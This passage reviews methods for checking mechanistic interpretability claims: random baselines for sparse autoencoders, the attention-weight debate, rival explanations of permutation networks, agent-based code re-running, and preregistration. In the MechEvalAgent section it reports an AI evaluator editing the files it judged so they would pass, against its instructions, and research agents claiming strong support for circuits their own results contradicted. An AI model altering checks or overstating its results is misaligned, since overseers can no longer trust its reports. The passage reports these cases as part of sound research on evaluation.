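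When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK found 3 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU and a fourth design, Matryoshka, found almost none. These three still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

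The low recovery rates are less serious than they look, because an SAE that finds only the most common features still captures much of what happens in the data. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all feature activity. Low recovery is most serious for rare features, which in a language model might include those for unusual or dangerous behaviour.

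It also shows that explained variance can be the same for an SAE that found many of the true features and one that found few. Explained variance can still be useful for comparing designs. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on another synthetic benchmark, whose features are correlated. With 20 active features, the designs ranked in the same order on explained variance and on average similarity to the true features, from TopK (0.897 and 0.644) down to Matryoshka (0.773 and 0.309).

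TopK's success may not carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues found that on real activations, TopK's advantage over partly random versions of itself was no larger than the other designs' advantage over theirs.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

On real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs that could learn only in part:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and stay fixed. The encoder still learns when each feature should be active.
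- In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights are random and stay fixed. The SAE learns only the activity thresholds and the feature directions.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Each SAE had 73,728 features. The summary of the results compares the baselines with fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These scores come from different baselines, though. For BatchTopK with 160 active features, the averages over three runs were:

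| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which does poorly on causal editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse on probing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on all four scores. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 significance tests for each score, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on single-feature probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. With only three runs each, some of the gaps that weren't significant may also be real.

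The frozen decoder is also a weaker null model than its name suggests, because the encoder still learns without restriction. Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the activity z, which comes from the encoder. A good score therefore shows that the decoder's feature directions don't matter for these two tests, but not that random features pass them. Korznikov and colleagues also drew the directions from a distribution that matched the covariance of real activations, so the directions weren't entirely uninformed.

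The frozen encoder is the fairer null model for both scores because each of its features responds to a random direction. Its single-feature probing score of 0.638 is well above guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since a few of tens of thousands of random features will correlate with any concept by chance. But only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90, so the interpretability score did distinguish the trained SAE from this baseline.

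In causal editing, an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to change the intended fact but leaves everything else intact. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the frozen ones 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama, a frozen-decoder JumpReLU SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, and the trained one scored only 0.527. In both cases the trained SAE barely edits anything, so its similarity to the baselines is little evidence about random features. There is a real effect to compare only at layer 12 of Gemma.

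### What can a soft-frozen decoder still learn?

The soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.728 at layer 12 is therefore the best evidence that causal editing doesn't require learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the decoder's directions can't match real features. By their calculation, the probability that a given feature lies within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. They suspect that SAEs learn mostly by slightly adjusting random directions, because an ordinary SAE's directions had hardly moved by the time it had made most of its gain in explained variance.

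But a cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. If the random starting direction r is at right angles to a real feature's direction u, the SAE can end up with 0.8r + 0.6u. That has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The calculation rules out only a cosine of 0.8 or more.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. Their results, with a frozen decoder that has the same kind of random start added for comparison, suggest that the permitted movement matters:

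| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest turn | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0° | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They take the stability of the probing and editing scores between cosine limits of 0.80 and 0.95 as a sign that the scores don't measure feature learning. The last row is evidence against this. Removing the final 18 degrees of allowed rotation lowers the causal editing score by 0.119, which is more than all the earlier restrictions combined and most of the distance to 0.5, the score of an edit that does nothing. A small learned component in each direction seems to account for much of the editing score, and a cosine limit of 0.8 leaves plenty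 of room for it. The probing score hardly changes, as expected, since it doesn't depend on the decoder.

### SAEs against simpler tools

An SAE can beat random baselines and still be no better than a plain linear probe at detecting a concept. A feature's activity is a weighted sum of the activation's values followed by a threshold, so a probe on one feature is close to a linear probe whose weights came from the SAE. Training a linear probe on the whole activation with labelled examples fits the weights to the concept directly. To be more useful than that probe, the SAE has to generalize better or be easier to interpret.

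Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 work that reported weaknesses in SAEs. They cite the sparse probing study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues as evidence that SAEs generalize poorly across tasks. They also cite a paper by Wu, Arora and colleagues whose title states that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering (shifting a model's activations to change its behaviour). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported negative results on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority. The frozen-baseline tables don't include a plain linear probe, so they don't establish how far the trained SAE's 0.721 falls short of one. These comparisons narrow the claim that SAEs are useful, but a feature can be real without being the best detector of a concept.

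### A result that didn't need the trained dictionary

Some SAE findings have passed a random-dictionary control. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied how supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers, changes the internals of Qwen3-1.7B. They ran 500 ordinary texts through the model before and after fine-tuning and encoded the activations at layers 14 and 22 with SAEs trained on the original model. For each model, they linked features in the two layers that were active on the same texts and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is 1 minus the fraction of all their distinct links that appear in both. If two models share 9,700 links, they have 10,300 distinct links in total, so the distance is 1 − 9,700/10,300, or about 0.058.

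Fine-tuned models differed from the original by 0.057 to 0.061. Models fine-tuned with different random seeds differed from one another by 0.034 to 0.038, so more than half of the apparent effect could have come from chance differences between runs. The difference from the original was still clearly larger than the difference between runs, and the same pattern appeared on Llama 3.1 8B.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the SAE encoder with 32,768 random directions, keeping the number of active features about the same. They measured the shift from fine-tuning in units of the standard deviation among runs trained with reinforcement learning instead. The shift was 15.9 standard deviations with the trained dictionary and 16.4 with the random one. This supports the claim that fine-tuning changes the activations, although they tried only one random dictionary. It doesn't support SAE features,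 because random directions detected the change about as well. Only the descriptions of which features changed depend on the trained SAE.

Chen and colleagues withdrew an earlier draft's figure of a 30.7 standard deviation shift for a different similarity measure. They had stored the similarities to four decimal places, and the reference similarities took only three values (0.9989, 0.9990 and 0.9991). The standard deviation was smaller than the rounding step, so dividing by it produced a huge number. They also withdrew a claim that the effect of preference training grew with the number of steps. The trend came from comparing graphs built on different types of graphics processor, and it disappeared when they rebuilt all the graphs on one type.

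A positive control also failed. On prompts for function calling, the task they had trained the models to do, the method couldn't detect even the change from SFT. They therefore drew no conclusion from its failure to detect a change from reinforcement learning on those prompts.

### Labelled groups against random groups

Random controls can also test the meanings researchers assign to features. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites the results on random transformers as a reason to tie feature labels to causal effects. It uses features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate a model's MLPs with sparsely active features. The method runs a few related prompts, looks at where each feature is active, and sorts features into named groups such as "Texas" or "Say (Austin)".

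For a prompt like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they suppressed the groups for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether Gemma 2 2B now gave the other state's capital. Each random control had the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside all the labelled groups:

| Domain | Pairs | Labelled groups succeed | Random groups succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
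| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters of pictures | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Both columns count the best of several attempts for each pair, with a search for the right strength. The labelled groups had up to seven combinations to choose from and the random groups had three draws, but that difference can't account for a gap this large. Choosing the most influential features, up to the same total influence, changed only 4.2% of the state capitals. With Dallas as the target, groups labelled by people succeeded for 38 of 49 states and the automatic groups for 40.

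The random groups often removed the original answer. In three of the four domains they suppressed it more than the labelled groups did, although they rarely produced the new one. If the test had measured only whether the original answer disappeared, the random features would have seemed at least as good as the labelled ones.

The experiment supports the labels for these prompts, more strongly for the capitals than for the paintings. But the random groups came from the same trained dictionary, so the experiment only compares choices of features within it and doesn't show that training the dictionary was necessary.

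### Did the controls overturn the features or the scores?

Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not a verdict on SAEs. For the real models this is right, though the criticism applies to some metrics more than others. It applies most to automated interpretability, where random networks and a tiny SAE could score about as well as the normal set-up. Explained variance separated trained from frozen SAEs every time, but it can't show that the directions are the right ones. The findings overturn the claim that high scores show features were learned, but there is little support for the claim that training an SAE adds nothing.

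On the synthetic data, three of the four designs missed most of the true directions even though they had the right number of features. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs trained on the same data shared only about 30% of their features, and a finding that individual features vary from seed to seed while the space they span together does not. An SAE may therefore describe that space well even if its individual features aren't the model's own units, which weakens the case that the model uses a particular feature. Repeating the capital-city swaps with groups from a random dictionary would test this directly. Birardi and Paulo suggest that their grouping might work on ordinary MLP units, without any trained dictionary.

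## What has independent re-analysis changed?

Baselines with random weights, labels or features test whether a result beats chance. An explanation can pass these tests and still be wrong, and in several cases this became clear only when a second team proposed a rival explanation or reran the first team's code.

### Attention weights

Many language networks compute a vector for each word of a text and then take a weighted average of the vectors. The weights, called attention weights, are positive and add up to 1. Researchers often displayed them as a heat map over the text, assuming that the words with high weights were responsible for the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption on BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions. The tasks were text classification, question answering, and deciding whether one sentence follows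 from another.

If the assumption were right, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace used the gradient and leave-one-out, which deletes a word and measures how much the output changes. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. For comparison, they also tested a simpler network in which each word's vector depends on that word alone. (For the classification tasks, the figures are for the first of the two classes.)

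| Task | BiLSTM, attention and gradient | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out | Simpler network, attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Gradients and leave-one-out are imperfect measures, but on average they agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2.

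In a second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained BiLSTM fixed and searched, text by text, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the prediction nearly unchanged. For one hostile film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 (clearly negative) both times. Randomly shuffling this review's weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

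The network's formula suggests why. The prediction is

ŷ = σ(Σₜ αₜ sₜ),

where αₜ is the attention weight of word t, sₜ is the score that the output layer gives to that word's vector, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. In a BiLSTM, each vector already contains information from the rest of the review, so "waste" and "was" might both score −4.6. Any weights then give σ(−4.6), or about 0.01. In the simpler network, "waste" might score −9.2 and "was" 0, and moving all the weight from one to the other would change the output from 0.0001 to 0.5.

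Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search treats each weight as a free-standing number. In the real network, learned parameters compute the weights from the word vectors, and perhaps no setting of those parameters would produce the alternative weights. They therefore trained a complete second model, the adversary, to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. Its training objective has the form

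(difference in predictions) − λ · (difference in attention weights),

where λ determines how strongly the adversary should avoid the original weights. This is a harder test, since one set of parameters has to work for all texts.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) used the same method and obtained adversaries for classification, but could not produce clearly different attention patterns for question answering and sentence inference. This narrows the original criticism, because the only alternative weights for those two tasks came from the search that set them freely. But failing to train an adversary is weak evidence that none exists. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the adversary must copy the original model's predictions on every text, including its mistakes, which pushes it to learn the same patterns in the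 data and therefore similar attention.

A successful adversary is also a different model, like ROAR's retrained networks, so the original may still depend on the words it attends to. Jain and Wallace's search tested the original model, but with weights it might never produce. Neither design settles what the original weights mean. In a recurrent classifier, a high weight doesn't show that the prediction depended on that word, but attention is a much better guide in networks that don't mix words before the averaging.

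### Two algorithms for the same network

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations. The network was given two rearrangements of five objects, out of 120 possible, and had to name the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and concluded that the networks used a different algorithm from the one the first paper proposed.

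Three cards are enough to explain the dispute. There are six ways to rearrange them, and each can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix with a 1 in column i and row j if the card in place i moves to place j, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network does the following:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of the two inputs.
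2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined rearrangement.
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix.

For the cards, this score is the number of places on which ab and c agree. The right answer scores 3, three wrong answers score 1 and the other two score 0. (The networks use more compact matrices, called irreducible representations, and for the corresponding one every score is lower by 1.)

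Stander and colleagues argue that the network instead works out answers to yes/no questions, such as whether the combined rearrangement takes the card in place 1 to place 3. Suppose the first rearrangement takes that card to place k, and the second takes the card in place m to place 3. The answer is yes if k = m. A neuron can test this by adding −2, 0 or 2 for k = 1, 2 or 3, and 2, 0 or −2 for m = 1, 2 or 3, because the sum is zero only when k = m. Its ReLU passes on only positive sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects the negative ones. The rearrangements for which the answer is yes form a coset, so the researchers call this a coset circuit.

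There are nine such questions for three cards. If the network scores each candidate by how many "yes" answers it shares with the true result, the scores are again 3, 1 and 0, so the two algorithms can't be told apart by their outputs. The nine answers are also the nine entries of ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined rearrangement, which Chughtai and colleagues recovered almost exactly from the hidden layer. They counted this as evidence of matrix multiplication, but a network that only answered the questions would pass the same test.

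Their ablations don't settle the question either. Removing the directions that held the main matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. This shows that the network depends on the information in those directions, but not how the network computes it.

Stander and colleagues examined single neurons in 128 networks for permutations of five objects and 100 for six. In nearly all neurons, the input from one permutation took only a few distinct values, one for each coset, which the matrix account doesn't predict. They then replaced the ReLU with the absolute value. On the coset account this should help, since one neuron can then detect both positive and negative sums. Accuracy was perfect, and the average loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. They say only that the matrix account doesn't predict this improvement, not that it predicts the opposite. They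 also found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the simplest representation, whose matrices are single numbers that record only whether a permutation is even or odd.

### Reconciling the two accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. The networks had learned sets of arrows that move onto one another when the cards are rearranged. For three cards, an example is the three arrows from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners, because each rearrangement corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle. For five cards, one such set has five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions.

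A neuron's input from a permutation x is the length of one arrow, after x has moved it, along a fixed direction **a**. Since x can only turn arrows into other arrows, this number has at most three possible values for the cards. That explains the few distinct values that Stander and colleagues saw. The matrices that move the arrows are the representations that Chughtai and colleagues had found. Together, the neurons give candidate z the score

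−Σ (b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′) · ReLU(**a** · (b − b′)),

summed over all pairs of arrows b and b′. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ moves nothing and the matrix in the middle leaves b′ alone. The largest products then come from b = b′, where the ReLU is zero, so they don't lower the score. Suppose the arrows have length 1 and measure 1, 0 and −1 along **a**. The right answer then scores 2, and the five wrong ones score 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1.

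The claim that networks build their solution from representations still holds, as does the finding by Chughtai and colleagues that networks with different random seeds use different representations. The claim that the hidden layer multiplies matrices does not fit this circuit, except in the even-or-odd case. The coset structure of the neurons, described in the rival account by Stander and colleagues, also holds. Stander and colleagues had claimed to have completely reverse engineered the network, but Wu and colleagues argue that neither earlier explanation was complete.

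To support this, they turned explanations into formal guarantees of accuracy. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy, which holds even if the explanation is wrong. The program builds an idealized network from the explanation, computes how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. For example, if the right answer is ahead by 5 and every score is off by at most 2, it is still ahead by at least 1. If the scores could be off by 3, the program can't count that input as correct, even though the network may well get it right.

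Trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations always gives the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful only if it makes the proof shorter. The arrow explanation helps because the idealized score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the winning margin is the same for every pair. The resulting program ran three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on five objects. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either of the two earlier explanations.

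The test is strict because a vague or incomplete explanation leaves large errors that the bound must account for. Wu and colleagues had to translate the competing explanations into programs themselves, and someone else might have found a better translation. For more than half of the networks, their own explanation did not reach the 95% guarantee either.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out that both earlier papers had passed peer review, and they use the dispute to argue for a shared platform for checking such claims. The case was also unusually favourable to the researchers, who could test every possible input and knew the mathematics of the task, advantages that nobody has with a large language model.

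### Running the code again

The disagreement over permutations was about what the results meant, but some errors are in the code behind the results, which reviewers rarely run. In *The Story is Not the Science* (February 2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues presented MechEvalAgent, an AI system that runs this code. It is built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and uses a checklist to assess whether the conclusions match the results, whether the experiments can be repeated, and whether the findings extend to another model or other data.

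Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 research outputs on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. AI agents produced 20 of them, half by repeating known studies and half by investigating open questions such as how a model recognizes sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories that human researchers published with their papers, including the one for ROME, a method for editing facts in a model.

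| Kind of output | Checklist items failed | No adequate measure of statistical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent repeating a known study | 25.0% | 100% |
| Agent on an open question | 24.3% | 100% |
| Human-written repository | 21.1% | 40% |

Over 90% of the outputs had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80% had at least one in coherence (the match between plan, results and conclusions). The reproducibility figure overstates the problem because MechEvalAgent ran each evaluation three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. The checklist also penalized repeated code and code blocks that stopped with an error, though the research agents often fixed those errors in the next block. Human judges agreed with MechEvalAgent's verdict on repeated code in only 30% to 40% of cases.

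One research agent repeated a study of how GPT-2 completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of its circuit's quality. MechEvalAgent got 0.72, because the research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The correct figure was higher, so the error didn't weaken the conclusion, but an undeclared choice of examples could just as easily have inflated the result. The human judge found nothing wrong with the research agent's output.

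Another agent claimed to have found the circuit a model uses to recognize unanswerable questions. In the agent's own validation, removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit is important. A third agent repeated the indirect-object study and concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. But its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning the circuit slightly favored the wrong name, while the original circuit had retained 87%.

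All three cases are agent-made research, so they don't overturn any published finding. Bai and colleagues also describe problems in two human-written repositories. One was missing experiment code, and the other had a notebook file that wouldn't open. These problems prevent others from checking a result, but the result may still be right.

MechEvalAgent's verdicts matched those of human judges more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the humans had found and 51 that they had missed. When Bai and colleagues didn't let it run code, agreement fell to about 45%. However, the judges were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them assessed each output. MechEvalAgent also needs supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was judging to make them pass, although its instructions forbade this.

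### Matching a published explanation

Research agents could also be tested by checking whether they reach the explanations human experts have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026) and came to distrust the method. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and had it design experiments to find out what each component does. A second language model judged which published description each answer matched. The agent did fairly well, but so did the same model when it saw a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments.

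Published explanations may be inaccurate, which is one reason to distrust evaluations that score agents against them. An earlier paper had described one attention head in a small Pythia model as a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head might still behave as described on the original study's sentences, so this result narrows the label more than it refutes it. But an evaluation that treats the label as correct would penalize an agent for noticing the problem.

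Claude may also have learned the answer in training. Without running any experiments, it could list the heads of the indirect-object circuit and their roles, though it never mentioned during the analysis that it recognized the task. Memorization could also explain how an agent can declare strong support for a circuit that scores −4.2%, and Bai and colleagues suspect it in such cases too.

To see how much the agent relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues replaced its experimental results with the mixture

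(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result.

The model's accuracy on the indirect-object task hardly changed until α exceeded 0.7, then dropped substantially, so memory alone doesn't explain its performance. Before the drop, the model may have been falling back on memory or may have recognized the real pattern through the noise.

Haklay and colleagues' alternative doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They measured this for every pair of heads in a circuit, then scored each way of grouping the heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores for groups whose members are interchangeable. On the five tasks they report, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and human experts' groupings scored higher, between 0.02 and 0.21. On four of the tasks, the agent's groupings tended to score higher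 when they were closer to the experts', but the fifth showed no relation. The score covers only which heads belong together, so a system could group them perfectly and still describe their function wrongly.

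## Which safeguards have rarely been shown to catch an error?

Some safeguards, such as preregistration and reporting checklists, appear in nearly every proposal for more reliable interpretability research but rarely in accounts of a claim that changed. A safeguard has a documented catch if someone can name the claim, the check that tested it, and the conclusion that changed. Weight randomization meets this standard because Adebayo and colleagues ran it on guided backpropagation, which then lost its reputation for explaining what a network has learned. Invented examples and successes in other sciences don't count.

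A researcher's prediction that fails a test the researcher ran also counts as a caught error, but it is weaker evidence because nobody can tell whether the prediction would otherwise have been published as a finding.

### Pass marks set in advance

A researcher who chooses the hypothesis or the metric after seeing the results can usually find a combination that works. Preregistration removes this freedom by requiring the researcher to make a dated record of the prediction, the test and the pass mark before looking at the data. Méloux and colleagues note that psychology and the social sciences adopted preregistration after a wave of false positives, but they recommend it for interpretability only in passing.

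An independent researcher made a detailed attempt in May 2026. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a transformer with 104,448 weights to read strings of brackets and report, at each position, how deeply they are nested and whether the string is still valid. Before the analysis, McCann set four numerical bars for an explanation of this network:

| Bar | What it measures | Pass mark | Result |
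|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Divergence between the network's predictions and those of the algorithm it is said to run | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| Weights | Largest mean squared difference between the weights of the explanation and the network | Below 0.001 | 0 |
| Patching | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of patching single components | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Ablation | The same for the loss after ablating single components | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

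Only the behaviour threshold could have failed, and the network missed it by a factor of 1.74. The weights had to match because the explanation is the trained network itself, with a role assigned to each part. The two correlations were also bound to be high because of how McCann replaced a method that had failed.

McCann originally planned to predict the effects with attribution patching, which estimates them with little compute by multiplying the gradient at a component by the change in its activation. In five training runs, the correlations between these predictions and the measured effects were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59, far below the 0.99 bar. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, with the component's average activation as the baseline. A theorem guarantees that the scores from this method equal the effect of mean ablation, apart from rounding, so the check can't fail.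 McCann says this and tells readers not to treat those passes as evidence for the explanation.

McCann had suspected that a thorough enough search would find one rotation that aligns both the weights and the activations of two networks from different training runs. This conjecture also failed to meet the pass marks. The best result left a weight error of about 0.28, 280 times the pass mark, and including the activations in the search made both the weight and activation errors worse.

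Both rejections count as catches, but they hardly needed a threshold set in advance, because anyone would notice a negative correlation where 0.99 was expected. Setting the threshold in advance mattered more for the behaviour test, where a researcher who chose it afterwards could have picked 0.0002 and reported a pass.

The verdict on attribution patching also applies less broadly than it seems to. McCann blames small, noisy gradients near the end of training. That is plausible for the loss, since training drives the loss towards a minimum, but patching studies often measure the difference between two logits, which has no such minimum.

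A threshold set in advance also leaves much of a study unconstrained. McCann calls the replacement of one training penalty the project's only deviation from its earlier plan, but the paper also reports using a tenth of the planned test samples, the new predictor, and a different way of building an explanation. No threshold covered the main finding, that the activations of separately trained networks differ by a random rotation, so an SAE trained on one network fails on another until someone undoes the rotation. McCann reached this finding by following up failed comparisons between networks. It is puzzling that the SAEs' feature directions matched closely across networks, because a random rotation of the features should have made them differ. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same random directions and changed little during training.

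### Other predictions that failed

*Not One Belief* (2026) registered two hypotheses about models under pressure from misleading arguments, and reports that both failed. The first was that a probe would predict the correctness of the model's next answer better than the model's stated confidence would. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The second was that stated confidence would rise while the probe's estimate did not, but stated confidence fell by 0.17.

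*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) found the reverse of the geometric pattern it had predicted for SAE features in Google's Gemma. It argues that freezing the analysis beforehand makes this unexpected result trustworthy. Freezing an analysis stops researchers from adjusting it to get the result they want, but it can't remove a bug or a poor measure already in it.

Readers can check that predictions were made before the results only if the record is public. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which learned rules survive pretraining, released its registration document and code. The document named seven results that would refute a group of predictions, and two of them occurred. Two studies outside interpretability kept private records. *LawKAN* (2026) logged 130 predictions, of which 83 met their thresholds and 29 were refuted, and offers its dated journal to editors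 and reviewers on request. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) acknowledges that its registration was internal, and cites its reporting of all ten hypotheses, six of them falsified, as grounds for trusting it.

These records show that researchers are often wrong about their own experiments and will say so if they have committed to a prediction. In each case, though, the failed prediction was their own rather than a claim another team had already published.

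### Correcting for the number of tests

If a researcher tests each of an SAE's 73,728 features for a link with some property and accepts any p-value below 0.05, about 3,700 features will pass even if none has such a link. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0000007. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this problem is well known wherever people test many hypotheses on high-dimensional data.

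The famous example of correction for multiple comparisons catching an error is the dead salmon study, from neuroscience. In interpretability, Méloux and colleagues found correlations in a BERT with random weights. They deliberately left out the correction and say that it would remove these correlations. Their example illustrates the danger, but it is not a case of the correction catching an error, since nobody had claimed that the random network recognized praise. Later work overturned claims about saliency maps, probes and circuits mostly through other kinds of check.

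Correcting for multiple comparisons can also increase the number of random networks needed as null models. Twenty are enough for a single test at the 5% level. But a researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or 1/240, which requires at least 239 random networks.

Leaving out a correction for multiple comparisons is sometimes justified. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of how small language models treat new words, registered four hypotheses and didn't correct across them, on the ground that each concerned a separate prediction. Its main hypothesis required a significant result in all nine versions of the experiment. That is much stricter than accepting a significant result in any one version, which would need a correction.

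### Reporting uncertainty

Researchers often measure uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of prompts from the original ones, with repeats allowed, recompute the score, and do this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. Méloux and colleagues note that this takes little compute because it reuses stored activations. Their example of a score usually reported without an interval is the share of activation swaps that change a model's answer as a hypothesis predicts. That share is calculated from a limited sample of swaps and often depends on a random search.

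Uncertainty estimates have caught errors in documented cases. *Not One Belief* did not count a 0.06 advantage as a success for the probe because of the uncertainty interval around it. Chen and colleagues compared random seeds and showed how much of a fine-tuning effect could be chance.

An interval computed by resampling prompts reflects uncertainty from the choice of prompts, not from the choice of explanation. Two different circuits could each reproduce 90% of a model's behaviour with a narrow interval around 90%, and neither interval would show that the other circuit exists. Méloux and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report all the explanations that fit equally well. They also say that better uncertainty estimates can't by themselves narrow these down to one.

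### Showing that a check could have come out differently

A check that finds no error may be too weak to detect one, or there may be no error to find. A positive control distinguishes these cases. Lan and colleagues want methods to recover a known mechanism, where one exists, before anyone applies them to an opaque model. They recommend InterpBench, a collection of 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits.

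Positive controls have a better record than the other safeguards here, though they have mostly corrected judgments about methods. Tests on compiled models showed that an apparent failure of ACDC, a circuit-finding method, was not the method's fault. Chen and colleagues did not trust a negative result because their control had failed. Under the plan in *Natural Ungrokking*, if an instrument failed its validity check, the predictions that depended on it counted as neither passed nor failed. One such check succeeded in only one of three training runs.

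McCann tried the reverse, testing a decoy that the bars should reject. The decoy was the trained network with some output weights averaged, so that it could no longer tell a nesting depth of 0 from 1, or 2 from 3. Its behaviour score was 0.226, against 0.00023 for the intact network on the same samples, and its weight error was 0.357, against 0. Damage this severe clearly raises both measures. But the intact network also missed the behaviour bar, and its weight error was zero only because it was compared with itself. A decoy with one small mistake would show more about what the bars can detect.

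### Checklists

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use saliency scores. It requires researchers to report, among other things, which output the scores explain, what counts as a feature, which baseline the scores are measured against, the number of samples and the random seeds. They must also report the result of at least one randomization test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, along with any known failure modes that apply. They don't have to pass any test. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal that no community has ratified.

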